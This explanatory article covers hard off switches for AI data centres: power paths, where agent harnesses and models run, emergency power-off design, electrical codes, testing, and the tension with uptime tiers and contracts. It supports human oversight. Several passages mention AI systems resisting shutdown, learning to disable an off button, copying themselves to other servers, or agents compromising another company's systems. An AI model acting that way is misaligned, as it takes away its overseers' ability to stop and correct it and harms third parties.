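# Emergency shutdown of AI compute: the physical off switch for data centres and its conflict with uptime

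## What an emergency shutdown has to switch off

An emergency shutdown of AI compute means stopping an AI system's computation immediately because of danger, without waiting for an orderly close. Large AI systems run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of servers with their power and cooling equipment and are carefully designed to prevent power interruptions. The most literal way to force a shutdown is to interrupt that power deliberately with a hard off switch, a physical control that cuts electricity to the AI hardware without relying on the software running there. Whether such a switch would work depends on how electricity reaches the chips and where the parts of the AI system are located.

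### From the grid to the chip

Power arrives from the utility at high voltage, often over two separate feeds. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (cabinets of heavy breakers and switches) distributes the current around the building. Backup generators, most of them diesel, usually connect at the switchgear too. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next. Its batteries and electronics keep equipment running when the grid supply fails, typically for a few minutes, and the generators start and take over in a fraction of that time. Past the UPS, power distribution units split the supply into smaller circuits, which run to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower it to roughly one volt. Many racks draw on two such chains at once, so the servers keep running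 if one fails. Layouts differ, and some operators also put batteries in the racks.

A breaker anywhere on this route cuts power to everything beyond it, unless another source feeds the same equipment. Opening the utility feed, the most obvious place to cut, therefore doesn't shut the equipment down, because the batteries take over immediately and the generators follow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and on-site backup power kept them running. The paper treats cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best.

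An emergency shutdown has to cut power after the batteries and generators, or cut every source together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two versions of an emergency chip shutdown: unplugging the whole data centre from both its primary and backup supplies, or unplugging only particular chips or servers. Unplugging the whole data centre also shuts down any unrelated computing inside it, so the paper advises against housing important non-AI machines alongside AI hardware.

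### Where an agent runs

A physical server in a cloud data centre usually runs a hypervisor, software that creates, runs and stops virtual machines (VMs). A VM is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others, and one server may hold dozens of them for different customers. The control plane is the management software that starts, stops and restarts machines across a data centre or cloud. If a server fails, the control plane can often restart its VMs on another server automatically.

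An AI agent also depends on model weights, an inference server and an agent harness. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are enough to run a copy elsewhere. They are stored as files, which the inference server loads into its processors' memory to compute the model's outputs. The agent harness is a separate and much smaller program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries out its actions.

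Suppose a software company sets an agent to fix bugs. The harness runs in a rented VM in Dublin. It sends the task and a record of the work so far to the model developer's inference servers in Texas. In the kind of service that *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes, the request joins a queue, and ordinary processors spread requests across the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation for one or more replicas of the model. The model's output returns as text, perhaps an instruction to run a command on a code-hosting company's server in Frankfurt. The harness runs the command, adds the result to its record and sends the task and updated record back to Texas. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds, and successive rounds may run on different GPUs.

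Cutting the power in Texas stops the model and every other customer's work on those machines, but the harness in Dublin keeps running and can send its next request somewhere else. Cutting it in Dublin stops the harness, so the servers in Texas receive no more requests from this agent. Neither cut undoes what the agent did in Frankfurt, where a program it started keeps running and an account it opened stays open. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* mentions, was similar in that OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems.

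Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security professor at the University of Toronto quoted in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, makes the same distinction. He says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But if the agent has already released a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, somebody has to interrupt all the copies at once, on every infected device.

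Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, focuses mainly on the harness. He told USA Today that a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code, can exist anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model when it loses the one it was using. He thinks the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole internet. That goes too far for the ordinary case, because the company renting the Dublin VM knows where its harness is, and a harness with no model to call does nothing. But Nguyen is right about a harness running on machines that nobody has identified. Because a harness can change models, a switch in Texas is certain to stop the agent only if the harness can't reach another model.

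The harness and the model are closest together when a developer trains or tests its own agents in its own data centre. Cutting the power there can stop both at once, so this is the most favourable case for a hard off switch.

### Four kinds of stop

Operators can stop such an agent in four ways, which differ mainly in how much software has to work properly for the stop to succeed.

The mildest shutdown is to end a process or a virtual machine. An administrator tells the operating system to kill the harness, or tells the hypervisor to stop the VM that contains it. This takes seconds and affects nobody else. But it relies on the operating system, the hypervisor and the control plane all carrying out the instruction, and a control plane configured to keep the service available may promptly start a new copy.

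Network isolation means cutting a machine's connections while leaving it powered. An engineer can do this with a firewall rule or by pulling out a cable, but only pulling the cable works independently of software. An isolated harness in Dublin can't reach the model or Frankfurt. If an engineer isolates a whole building, a training run that needs only the machines inside can continue. Isolation keeps memory intact, so investigators can look at what the system was doing. In the Guillotine design's "severed" state, the model loses every channel to the outside while its processors stay on for inspection.

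Withdrawing credentials leaves every machine running and connected but takes away the keys and passwords the agent uses to get into other systems. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product like this called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product controls, so an agent that has picked up a password elsewhere or opened its own account keeps that access.

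Cutting power stops the agent and everything else running on the affected hardware. It also erases volatile memory, which holds data only while it has power. The model's weights remain in storage, so the developer, or anyone else with a copy, can start the model again later.

### The large red switch

The proposed large red off switch in data centres would let a person trigger that last kind of stop by hand. Who first proposed it can't be identified. The image dates from at least 2016, when *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, described the need for a human operator to press "the big red button" now and then, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over*. Their button stood for any interruption by an operator, and they worried that a learning agent might learn to disable it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut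 Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a blog post from the weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in late 2023, already treats an emergency off button for any powerful AI as a common suggestion. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the group ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI development, complains that AI engineers have nothing like the emergency buttons on factory equipment.

Guillotine is probably the most developed published design for an emergency shutdown. Mickens and colleagues, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, propose a special hypervisor for models that might be dangerous, with physical kill switches in case the isolation in software, network and chips fails. The design has three states more drastic than the severed state. "Offline" powers down all the processors, including those that run the hypervisor, and disconnects the power and network cables in a way that staff can reverse.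 "Decapitation" damages the cables, which must then be replaced before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the hardware and the surrounding infrastructure by fire, flooding or other means. The paper reports no working prototype, and Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion is speculative because the systems they have in mind did not yet exist.

Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, calls for "dumb" mechanical circuit breakers on power inputs, with no connection to the internet. This design is cruder than Guillotine's, which may be an advantage, because Guillotine's kill switches depend on a computer, the administrator's console. However, Rosenfeld's breakers would trip automatically and cut power to the internet as well as to AI, a far larger undertaking than stopping one data centre. A hand-operated switch at a single site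 could use the same simple mechanics for the narrower job. Many data centres already have a button that looks like such a switch, the emergency power off (EPO), which cuts power to a room for fire and electrical safety. It is popularly called the "Big Red Button", as in Donelan (2021), *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*.

The basic case for the switch comes from industrial machinery. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI kill switches, cites emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. Each can halt a process from outside it. Most ways of stopping an AI agent don't meet that standard because they rely on code running on computers that the agent may have altered. A compromised hypervisor could report that it had stopped a VM that was still running, and a compromised control plane could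 restart a stopped one. Opening a breaker cuts power to the chips whatever the software reports, as long as no other source supplies them, and staff can confirm the result on an independent power meter.

The external kill switches that the same benchmark paper studies have to induce what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, a disposition in the AI to accept outside correction. Nobody knows how to guarantee that disposition in a very capable system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems that actively prevent humans from shutting them down as an additional challenge for off-switches. Cutting the power works without corrigibility, but someone must be willing to use the switch and able to reach it while the computation is still on the hardware that the switch controls.

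Second Thoughts raises the doubt that an AI frightening enough to make people try to shut it down might already have hacked the shutdown software or copied itself to an independent server. A hard off switch is a good answer to hacked software, but it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

### "Kill switch" and the missing plug

In the public debate of 2026, "kill switch" covers much more than a breaker. USA Today uses it as a catch-all for any hardware or software guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted actions by AI agents, and even includes research into how models work. The US bill of that name would have a company disable or throttle technical processes, with no physical switch involved, according to the German broadcaster DW. ControlAI uses the term mainly for a set of procedures and protocols. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* uses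 it for a legal power to close data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" for a national or international capacity to halt AI development, and the open questions include which institution should be in charge of it.

People who reject "the kill switch" are therefore often rejecting different things. The most common objection is that there is no single plug to pull. Axios argues that powerful AI systems run across many computers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that the data centres are scattered across the globe and have robust backup systems. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP, in the article NDTV carried, that no single person controls AI as a whole. This dispersal is largely deliberate. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software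 engineers consider a single point of failure a devastating criticism of a design and explicitly plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines.

These objections are correct, and they rule out one button for all of AI, but they count much less against a switch at a particular site. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that stopping a system on a global scale would be almost impossible but that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, but they too judge, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward.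 They say it is unclear whether a system that has spread across personal computers could be shut down at all.

An AI system that runs in several known data centres has no single plug, but each site can have its own switch. A developer that serves a model from five sites needs five switches, a way to operate them together, and an accurate list of everywhere else the model runs. The switches can still work at sites with backup power if each is placed on the power path where it cuts off that supply too. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most wanted in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. In those cases, somebody could also draw up the list of places where the model runs.

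Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected more broadly, telling Hall that it is "reductive" to treat such a web of interconnected technologies as having one switch. That is a fair criticism if the switch is meant to describe the whole problem, but the more serious difficulty is timing. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, warns that by the time operators notice an escape attempt, the system could have code running elsewhere, on stolen computers or in the data centre of a state that would refuse to turn it off. Nobody has shown a present-day system surviving a shutdown in that way on its own initiative, so the warning is a forecast about more capable systems. If it came true, cutting power to every building on the operators' list would not stop the copy running elsewhere.

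## Building a switch that cuts the power

The closest existing equivalent to a hard off switch is the emergency power off (EPO) button. Formally a "disconnecting means", it can cut power to a single piece of equipment or an entire installation from one point, as Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015) explains. Its designers had fire in mind, and some features that suit a fire are wrong for shutting down an AI system that its operator no longer controls.

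### Where the button came from

Histories of the emergency power-off switch usually start with a fire on 2 July 1959 in an Air Force computer room deep inside the Pentagon. The room had no sprinklers, and stacks of magnetic tape fed the flames for hours. Parts of the fire reignited after firefighters had put them out, according to Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005). Officials first blamed an electrical defect but later found that a temporary light bulb, left on by a workman, had ignited a fibreboard ceiling, according to WETA's *The Pentagon Goes Up in Flames, 1959* (2015). Early press reports put the loss at $30 million, while the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes US fire and electrical standards, put it at more than $7 million. Three years after the fire, the NFPA released its first standard for protecting computer rooms, now known as NFPA 75, according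 to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*.

Donelan, who has designed data centres without the button, gives a different account. In the 1950s IBM published construction specifications for the rooms that housed its mainframes, and everyone else copied them. The button came with wiring methods that IBM wanted to use and that departed from the normal rules. Insurers also liked the button because a mainframe could cost more than the building around it. The two accounts are compatible, but Donelan's explains today's rules better. The US electrical code still requires the button in exchange for relaxed wiring rules, and neither WETA nor the Arlington Fire Journal reports that anyone at the Pentagon had trouble cutting the power.

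### What happens when someone presses it

*Never push the Big Red Button* (Satchell, 2021) describes the simplest version. Inside a breaker panel, an electric coil holds a heavy switch called a contactor in position. Pressing the button opens the contactor and cuts power to every circuit in that panel. Lights, convenience outlets and door locks keep working because their power comes from elsewhere. In larger installations, the button sends a signal to several breakers, each with a shunt trip, a small coil that releases the breaker's spring. The button carries only a weak control current, so it can be far from the equipment it shuts down.

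According to Lamendola's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*, backup power is one reason the electrical code has special rules for computer rooms. Generator controls start the engines whenever the grid supply is lost, so the button has to disconnect the UPS from the equipment and also keep the generators from starting or connecting. Riello UPS's *When Should You Use Emergency Power Off (EPO) With A UPS System?* describes EPO circuits that shut down generators along with the UPS.

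The button's effect on a UPS depends on the model. On one large unit, it trips the output breaker and the battery breakers, according to Schneider Electric's *Symmetra PX 250/500*. It also turns off the inverter, which makes alternating current from the batteries, and the static bypass, an electronic path that carries grid power around the inverter. On a smaller model in the same family, the button trips only the battery breakers, and Schneider Electric says customers need an optional shunt trip on the upstream breaker to turn off the input power. A designer who assumed that all EPO terminals worked the same way could leave the UPS's input cable live.

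### What the rules require

The NFPA's National Electrical Code (NFPA 70) is the main US rulebook for wiring. The 2026 edition is current, and preparations for the 2029 edition have begun, according to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code*. An edition is legally binding only where a state or city has adopted it. In September 2025, for example, a committee at the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025) was reviewing each of the 2026 changes.

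Article 645 of the National Electrical Code covers rooms for information technology equipment. Section 645.10 requires a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a designated zone of it, and a similar means for the room's dedicated heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The same action must close the fire and smoke dampers. According to *NEC 645.10*, a post by a building official who writes as jar546, authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily, the controls must be grouped and labelled, and one control may serve both the equipment and the cooling. Each zone needs a way to contain fire or smoke. Designers may add protection against unintended use. Section 645.11 requires the disconnect to separate the UPS battery from its load as well.

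These requirements are optional. Under Article 645, a designer who provides the disconnect and meets five other conditions, including fire-resistant walls and restricted access, may use cheaper or more convenient wiring methods, for example under a raised floor. A designer who wires the room to the ordinary rules doesn't have to follow Article 645 and needs no EPO. The six conditions were in section 645.4 of the 2023 edition and are in 645.5 of the committee draft for the 2026 edition (NFPA, 2024). In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, jar546 concludes that the disconnect remains optional after the move. He admits that he enforced 645.10 for years on projects that could have declined it, and that none of the engineers who argued with him knew enough to point this out.

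Designers use this freedom. A contributor to the electricians' forum thread *UPS Disconnect Switch* says that data centres built in the last 10 to 15 years have followed Article 645 "very infrequently", though plenty of older ones did. That is one practitioner's impression, but it fits Donelan's claim that several technology companies copied his button-free designs. Article 645 itself also lets designers omit the remote controls for what the code calls critical operations data systems, if the site has an approved procedure for removing power, qualified people always on hand to advise firefighters, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable underfloor cables.

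Local law can be stricter. *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations, a safety order, requires the disconnect, with an exception. In *Why do we use facilities with EPO's?*, a network engineer reported from conversations with power designers in 2007 that fire codes in dense cities typically required one EPO for the whole building.

The NFPA 75 standard has legal force only where a local authority adopts it. NFPA lists the 2024 edition as the most recent and has been collecting proposals for the next one (NFPA, 2026). Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, reported that the version then in force called for a way to cut power to all electronic equipment and all dedicated cooling, with controls at the principal exit doors. The electrical code has since relaxed the rule on where the controls go. TechTarget dates the change to the 2011 edition, which allows a single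 switch in a nearby room if the inspector and the fire marshal agree.

The third rule is PE-10, a control in the computer security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. Its current version, Revision 5, requires an organisation to be able to shut off power to a system or individual components in an emergency, to place the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and to protect them from unauthorised use, according to Open Security Architecture. It is in the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, also requires the switches to be near more than one exit, labelled and covered, according to Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*. Outside such programmes, the control may not be binding. Tarleton State University's *PE-10*, for example, lists it as discretionary under state and university-system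 rules.

PE-10 comes closer than the fire rules to what an AI operator needs. An older version, preserved in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, called for the ability to cut power to any component "that may be malfunctioning or threatened" without making staff approach it. A server running an agent that has escaped its restrictions would fit that description. But a switch that depends on the building's network could still satisfy PE-10, and PE-10 doesn't cover rack batteries. A developer that owns a modern data centre may have no EPO to convert. If it has one, compliance with these rules doesn't show that the button would stop an AI system.

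### What has to change for use against an AI system

The AI switch should run on dedicated copper wire from the control to the trip coils, with no network interface anywhere along it. A fire EPO can reasonably be triggered by a computer. Riello lists the fire alarm panel and building management software among the things that may trigger one, and the machine-room system described in UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* also trips automatically on smoke, excessive heat or water under the floor. But an agent that broke into the building management software could use its connection to the EPO to cause a false trip. It would be worse if the staff's own button ran through the software, because the agent could then disable it.

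Designers then have to decide whether a broken wire should shut the room down. Riello notes that an EPO circuit is typically closed and opens to start the shutdown, so a cut wire also shuts the room down. The alternative is a circuit that needs current to trip the breakers, in which case a cut wire disables the button without any visible sign. The closed circuit is safer against a runaway system but worse for uptime. One compromise is to use the circuit that needs current to trip, send a small monitoring current through it so that a break raises an alarm, and run two separate circuits so that one broken wire doesn't disable the switch.

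Batteries in the racks need their own disconnect. They are wired between the switchgear breakers and the chips, and their electronics can't distinguish an emergency shutdown from a power failure, so they start supplying the servers when the power is cut. The switch therefore has to open a contact at each battery shelf over the same dedicated wiring. NFPA 75 offers little guidance on the batteries themselves, because NFPA removed all the lithium-ion requirements from the 2024 edition and left them to a separate standard, NFPA 855.

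On-site generation raises a similar problem. Gas turbines, fuel cells, solar panels and large battery installations may connect at a different point from the diesel generators, and some run all the time rather than only during an outage. A switch designed to cut only the grid supply and the backup generators would miss a turbine that feeds the hall directly. The designer should start with the electrical drawing of the whole site and mark every source that can reach the AI hardware, including through paths that are normally open.

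Zones let staff stop one group of machines without stopping the rest. Without them, people will be slower to press the button, because it would also take down unrelated customers. The electrical code already permits zones, and Revision 5 of PE-10 explicitly allows an organisation to name individual components. Each zone has to match the workload. If a training run spans two halls and the button covers one, half the chips keep running, and the control plane may move work from the stopped hall to the other. A site therefore needs a control for each zone and one for all of them together. The fire rules require each zone to contain smoke and flame, so an AI zone that cuts across fire walls is better built as a separate circuit beside the EPO than as a replacement for it.

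An AI shutdown should normally leave the cooling on, because stopping shared cooling would overheat neighbouring zones that were meant to keep running. Firefighters want the ventilation off and the dampers shut to keep smoke and flame from spreading, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI shutdown. Richard Sawyer, a data-centre engineer whose 2007 talk Miller reported, recommended three separate buttons: one for the power distribution units that feed the racks, one for the cooling and one for the UPS feed. This arrangement would suit an AI switch fairly well, because staff could cut power to the racks without stopping the cooling.

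Sawyer's rule for the control was "Make it accessible, but don't make it easy." He wanted a cover with an alarm, an action that takes several deliberate steps, and cameras to discourage sabotage. Accidental presses have caused enough outages to justify this. UpGuard's *PE-10*, a guide from a security company, suggests covers, breakable seals or keyed guards, and warns that they mustn't delay authorised use in an emergency. The guard on an AI switch should be mechanical, because a badge reader or password prompt relies on computers that the agent may have compromised, and could lock staff out when they need the switch.

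EPO buttons are placed by exits because people leaving a burning room and firefighters entering it pass them. An alarm about an AI system is more likely to reach people at desks in an operations room, so the main control belongs in a room staffed day and night, with a second one elsewhere in case staff can't reach the first. A mechanical key should open every door on the way. Satchell's door locks kept their power after the button was pressed, but a powered lock can still stay locked if its controller accepts commands over the network.

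Last, the power has to stay off until a person restores it by hand. Some equipment already works this way. At UC San Diego, staff need a key to reset the system. According to Schneider Electric's *What is EPO in Smart-UPS SRT?*, that model shuts off without switching to battery, and someone must restart it manually. For stationary batteries, the electrical code requires that a remotely operated disconnect can be locked open if its controls are out of sight of the batteries, as EC&M's *Battery Room Disconnecting Means* explains. Without such a lock, an automatic transfer switch could reconnect the hall after a few seconds, or someone with access to a breaker's remote-close function could do it from a keyboard. The lock must therefore block the closing mechanism as well as trip the breaker. Staff should also set the servers to stay off when power returns, because many will otherwise boot automatically.

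### One hall, breaker by breaker

A simple example is a building with one AI hall. Two grid feeds reach the main switchboard through breakers A and B, and either can carry the full load. Diesel generators connect to the same switchboard through breaker G. The switchboard feeds a UPS, whose batteries connect through breaker T, and the UPS feeds the racks through output breaker O. A maintenance bypass, breaker M, is normally open and can carry current around the UPS during servicing. Each rack also has a small battery. Cooling, lights, doors and fire detection run from a separate board with its own supply, which the emergency switch does not cut.

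The chips stop when breaker O opens, if M is also open and the rack batteries are disconnected. The other breakers provide a backup in case O fails to open.

| Order | What the switch does | Why at this point | What keeps running if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks the generator start signal and locks G open | Opening the grid feeds would start the generators | If O has stuck, the hall goes dark, then may come back within seconds on generator power |
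| 2 | Disconnects the rack batteries | They take over as soon as O opens | The servers, until the rack batteries run down, even with every breaker open |
| 3 | Opens O, and M if it is closed | This stops the chips | If O sticks, the hall runs until steps 4 and 5 finish; if M sticks closed, until step 5 |
| 4 | Opens T | The UPS batteries can no longer feed the hall | If O has stuck, the whole hall, typically for a few minutes |
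| 5 | Opens A and B | This removes the last source | If O or M has stuck closed, the whole hall, indefinitely, on one remaining feed |

Simple timer relays can run the whole sequence in about a second, without software. The order matters in only two places. The generators must be blocked before the grid breakers open, and the rack batteries must be shut off before O or at the same time.

With all five steps in place, no single stuck breaker can keep the hall running. A missed rack battery can still run its servers for some minutes, which could be long enough to send data out if the network equipment also has power. A fault in something the steps share, such as the control wire or the supply that energises the trip coils, would defeat all five at once. The second circuit guards against this, and each circuit should have its own small battery.

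If the racks draw on two power chains, each UPS breaker in the table has a counterpart on the second chain, and a switch that opened only one chain would leave the racks running. In a building where several halls share the switchboard, staff would want to leave A, B and G alone. A zone switch would instead open the breaker that feeds one hall's UPS and bypass, open O and T, and disconnect the rack batteries. It would not need to block the generators, because the open breaker separates the hall from both the grid and the generators.

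### Testing the switch

A full test is least disruptive during commissioning, before the hall runs any real work. Engineers can connect load banks, large electric heaters that imitate servers, bring the hall up to its rated power and press the button. They should repeat this with the hall on battery, on generators and on the maintenance bypass, since the switch has to work in all of these states. They should also cut one control wire and confirm that the alarm sounds and the other circuit still trips the breakers. Once the power is off, they should try every remote command that might restore it. Load banks have no rack batteries and don't boot when power returns, so engineers need real racks to test the batteries and the restart.

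The measurement has to come from instruments outside the equipment under test. Schneider Electric notes that the event log on some of its UPS models doesn't record an emergency power-off (EPO) event. A separate recorder on the rack supply can show when the voltage reached zero and whether it stayed there.

After the hall goes into service, most tests are partial. UpGuard advises operators to schedule functional tests in planned maintenance windows, to record the dates, results and repairs, and to train staff at least once a year on where the switches are. During a window, engineers can disconnect the trip coils, press the button and check that the signal reaches each breaker. This shows that the button and wiring work, but not that a breaker that has been closed for three years will open. In a hall with two power chains, they can then trip the breakers on one chain while the other powers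 the racks, and test the other chain next time. The two tests cover every breaker, but not the case where both chains open at once.

A more thorough test is a zone test, in which staff move the work out of one zone, leave its servers powered and press the real button. They learn whether everything in the zone goes off, whether anything outside it does, and how long the rack batteries keep the servers running if their disconnects fail. Testing each zone in turn eventually covers the whole hall, but not the parts that only a site-wide shutdown uses, such as the generator block and the control that operates all zones at once.

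Without a full live test, nobody will have seen all the breakers open together under the real load, however good the records are. Earlier tests also can't account for later changes. A technician may have run a temporary cable from a neighbouring hall, added racks with a different battery shelf, or connected a new turbine on the wrong side of a breaker. Comparing the electrical drawing with the actual cables and metering every rack during a zone test will catch some of these changes. The operator gets another chance to run the full test when it replaces the hardware. Once the hall's work has moved elsewhere, the operator can cut its power with little disruption before removing the old racks.

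## Why uptime tiers stand against an off switch

A hard off switch is a single control that can defeat every protection an operator has bought against losing power. The industry grades those protections in four uptime tiers, I to IV, by how well a data centre withstands maintenance and faults. The Uptime Institute, a company that advises on and certifies data centres, created the tiers in the mid-1990s. Owners pay more for a higher tier because a stop would hurt them or their customers, so a switch that can stop everything at once looks like a step backwards.

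### What each tier has to survive

Each tier includes everything in the tier below it (Uptime Institute, 2021). A Tier I site has a UPS, a generator and dedicated cooling, but no spares, so it stops for maintenance and for almost any serious fault. *Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance*, a white paper by Turner, Seader and Brill last revised in 2005, advised shutting such a site down completely once a year for repairs.

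Tier II adds spare components. A hall that needs four UPS modules might have five, so one can fail without stopping the machines. But the power still travels along a single path, and maintenance on that path means shutting the machines down.

Tier III adds a second path, and staff can take any component out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. The industry calls this concurrent maintainability. An unplanned fault or a staff mistake can still stop the site. *Mission Related* (Traver, 2020), a presentation by an Uptime Institute vice president, notes that single points of failure may remain.

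A Tier IV data centre has to keep running through any single fault, any failures that fault causes, and most human errors. Its two power paths are always live and run through physically separate compartments. According to a Siemens summary of the standard, Tier III also requires two live paths between the UPS and the racks, but further upstream the second path can stay idle until needed.

The off switch and the tiers conflict most directly in the wiring between the UPS and the computers, where Turner and colleagues found that 98 per cent of infrastructure failures happened. The remedy was to feed each computer from two independent power chains. United Parcel Service opened the first site designed this way in 1994. A hard off switch has to cut both chains, so it brings back the single point of failure that the second chain removed.

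The tests for uptime and for the off switch also conflict. Before it certifies a finished building, the Uptime Institute runs what it calls a complete "pull the plug" test, which the building passes if the computers stay on, while the off switch passes only if it shuts them all down.

### The arithmetic of a false trip

Turner and colleagues also used records of real sites to publish the availability figures that people still attach to the tiers: 99.671 per cent for Tier I, 99.741 for Tier II, 99.982 for Tier III and 99.995 for Tier IV. The downtime a tier allows is 100 per cent minus its figure, multiplied by the period, a formula that 7x24 Exchange, an association of data-centre professionals, also gives. Tier IV therefore allows 0.005 per cent of a year's 8,760 hours, or about 26 minutes.

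A false trip is a shutdown set off by accident, sabotage or a mistaken alarm. It might keep a data hall down for, say, 12 hours while staff find out what happened and restart thousands of machines.

| Tier | Availability figure | Downtime allowed per year | Allowance used by one 12-hour false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99.671% | 28.8 hours | 5 months |
| II | 99.741% | 22.7 hours | 6 months |
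| III | 99.982% | 1.6 hours | 7.6 years |
| IV | 99.995% | 26 minutes | 27 years |

For a Tier IV operator that promised its board 99.995 per cent uptime, one wrong press would therefore use up 27 years of allowed downtime. One such trip every ten years would by itself limit the site to 99.986 per cent, which narrowly meets the Tier III figure but falls well short of the Tier IV one.

The Uptime Institute no longer endorses these numbers. In 2009 it removed every reference to expected downtime per year, and the current standard assigns no availability to any tier, because the way staff run a site can matter as much as its design. The institute's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, gives another reason in *99 Red Flags* (Lawrence, 2019): a mathematical model can show a site reaching 99.999 per cent while the design still has several single points of failure. *Data Center Tiers*, a guide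 from the computer maker HPE, still lists 99.741, 99.982 and 99.995 per cent as expected uptime. It pairs 99.741 with 22 hours of downtime, which belongs to the 99.749 that Turner and colleagues printed for Tier II elsewhere in their paper.

The original Tier IV figure of 99.995 per cent, the strictest in the industry, also allowed for occasional use of the EPO button, so it is a poor argument for having no button at all. Turner and colleagues assumed that a Tier IV site would go down only because of a fire alarm or an EPO, and at most once in five years. They thought only the best tenth of Tier IV sites would do that well. Their figures are slightly inconsistent, because they describe this record as four perfect years and one at 99.954 per cent, which is a four-hour outage, and that averages 99.991 per cent. To reach 99.995 per cent, a site with four-hour outages could have only about one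 every nine years.

Availability also doesn't measure how often outages happen. One 12-hour outage and 144 five-minute outages give the same percentage. 7x24 Exchange points out that when each outage causes a fixed loss regardless of length, planners also need the number of outages. This applies to AI training because every abrupt stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint, the saved state from which a run can resume. For an off switch, false trips per decade is probably a more useful target than a high availability percentage.

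### How contracts turn downtime into money

Customers generally buy a promise of availability rather than a tier. The promise is usually in a service-level agreement, the part of a contract that sets a minimum availability and what the provider owes if it falls short, normally a credit against the bill.

Suppose a customer pays $1 million a month for 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The contract refunds 10 per cent of the fee if availability falls below that level and 30 per cent if it falls below 99 per cent. If the off switch trips by mistake and shuts the data hall down for 12 hours, availability for the month drops to 98.3 per cent and the provider owes the customer $300,000. If 20 customers in the hall have the same contract, the provider owes $6 million in total.

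That example is probably generous to the customer. Lawrence, the Uptime Institute's research director, writes that providers set the promised uptime to maximise profit, high enough to attract customers but low enough to keep payouts small. He adds that they weight the contracts so that payouts are "only ever tiny". If he is right, service credits are a fairly weak reason to refuse an off switch. An operator would worry more about lost work and departing customers.

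Contracts can also exclude an emergency shutdown from the uptime target. Lawrence notes that the definition of downtime varies between providers and that many agreements don't cover maintenance or don't separate it clearly. A test of the switch in an announced maintenance window would fit easily into such terms. A real emergency is harder to define in a contract, because the person at the switch can't know in advance whether the alarm is justified. If the contract excuses only shutdowns that prove necessary, staff have a financial reason to wait for proof.

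A better clause would exclude any shutdown that authorised staff order in good faith under a written procedure, even if the alarm was mistaken. Accidental presses and sabotage would still count against the provider, the party that can prevent them. Customers would reasonably want a limit on the excluded hours, or a lower price, since the clause moves the loss to them. Removing the penalty for stopping may be enough to change a decision made in a hurry, but service still goes down, so a hospital or a bank that depends on the hall needs somewhere else to run its systems.

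### The record of false trips

The best-known case of sabotage happened on 15 April 2007, when a disgruntled technician pressed the EPO button at the data centre that controls California's electricity grid. Miller reported that the FBI called it deliberate sabotage, and that officials thought it could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday night. The technician faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *EPO*, an article by Total Uptime, which sells outage protection.

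New York's case looks more like an accident, though nobody has established who caused it or why. On 29 August 2021 the control centre for the city's subway lost power. The engineering firm WSP, whose findings Donelan quotes, examined the equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment and concluded that someone had most likely pressed the EPO button by hand. The button had no protective cover and still had none when WSP investigated.

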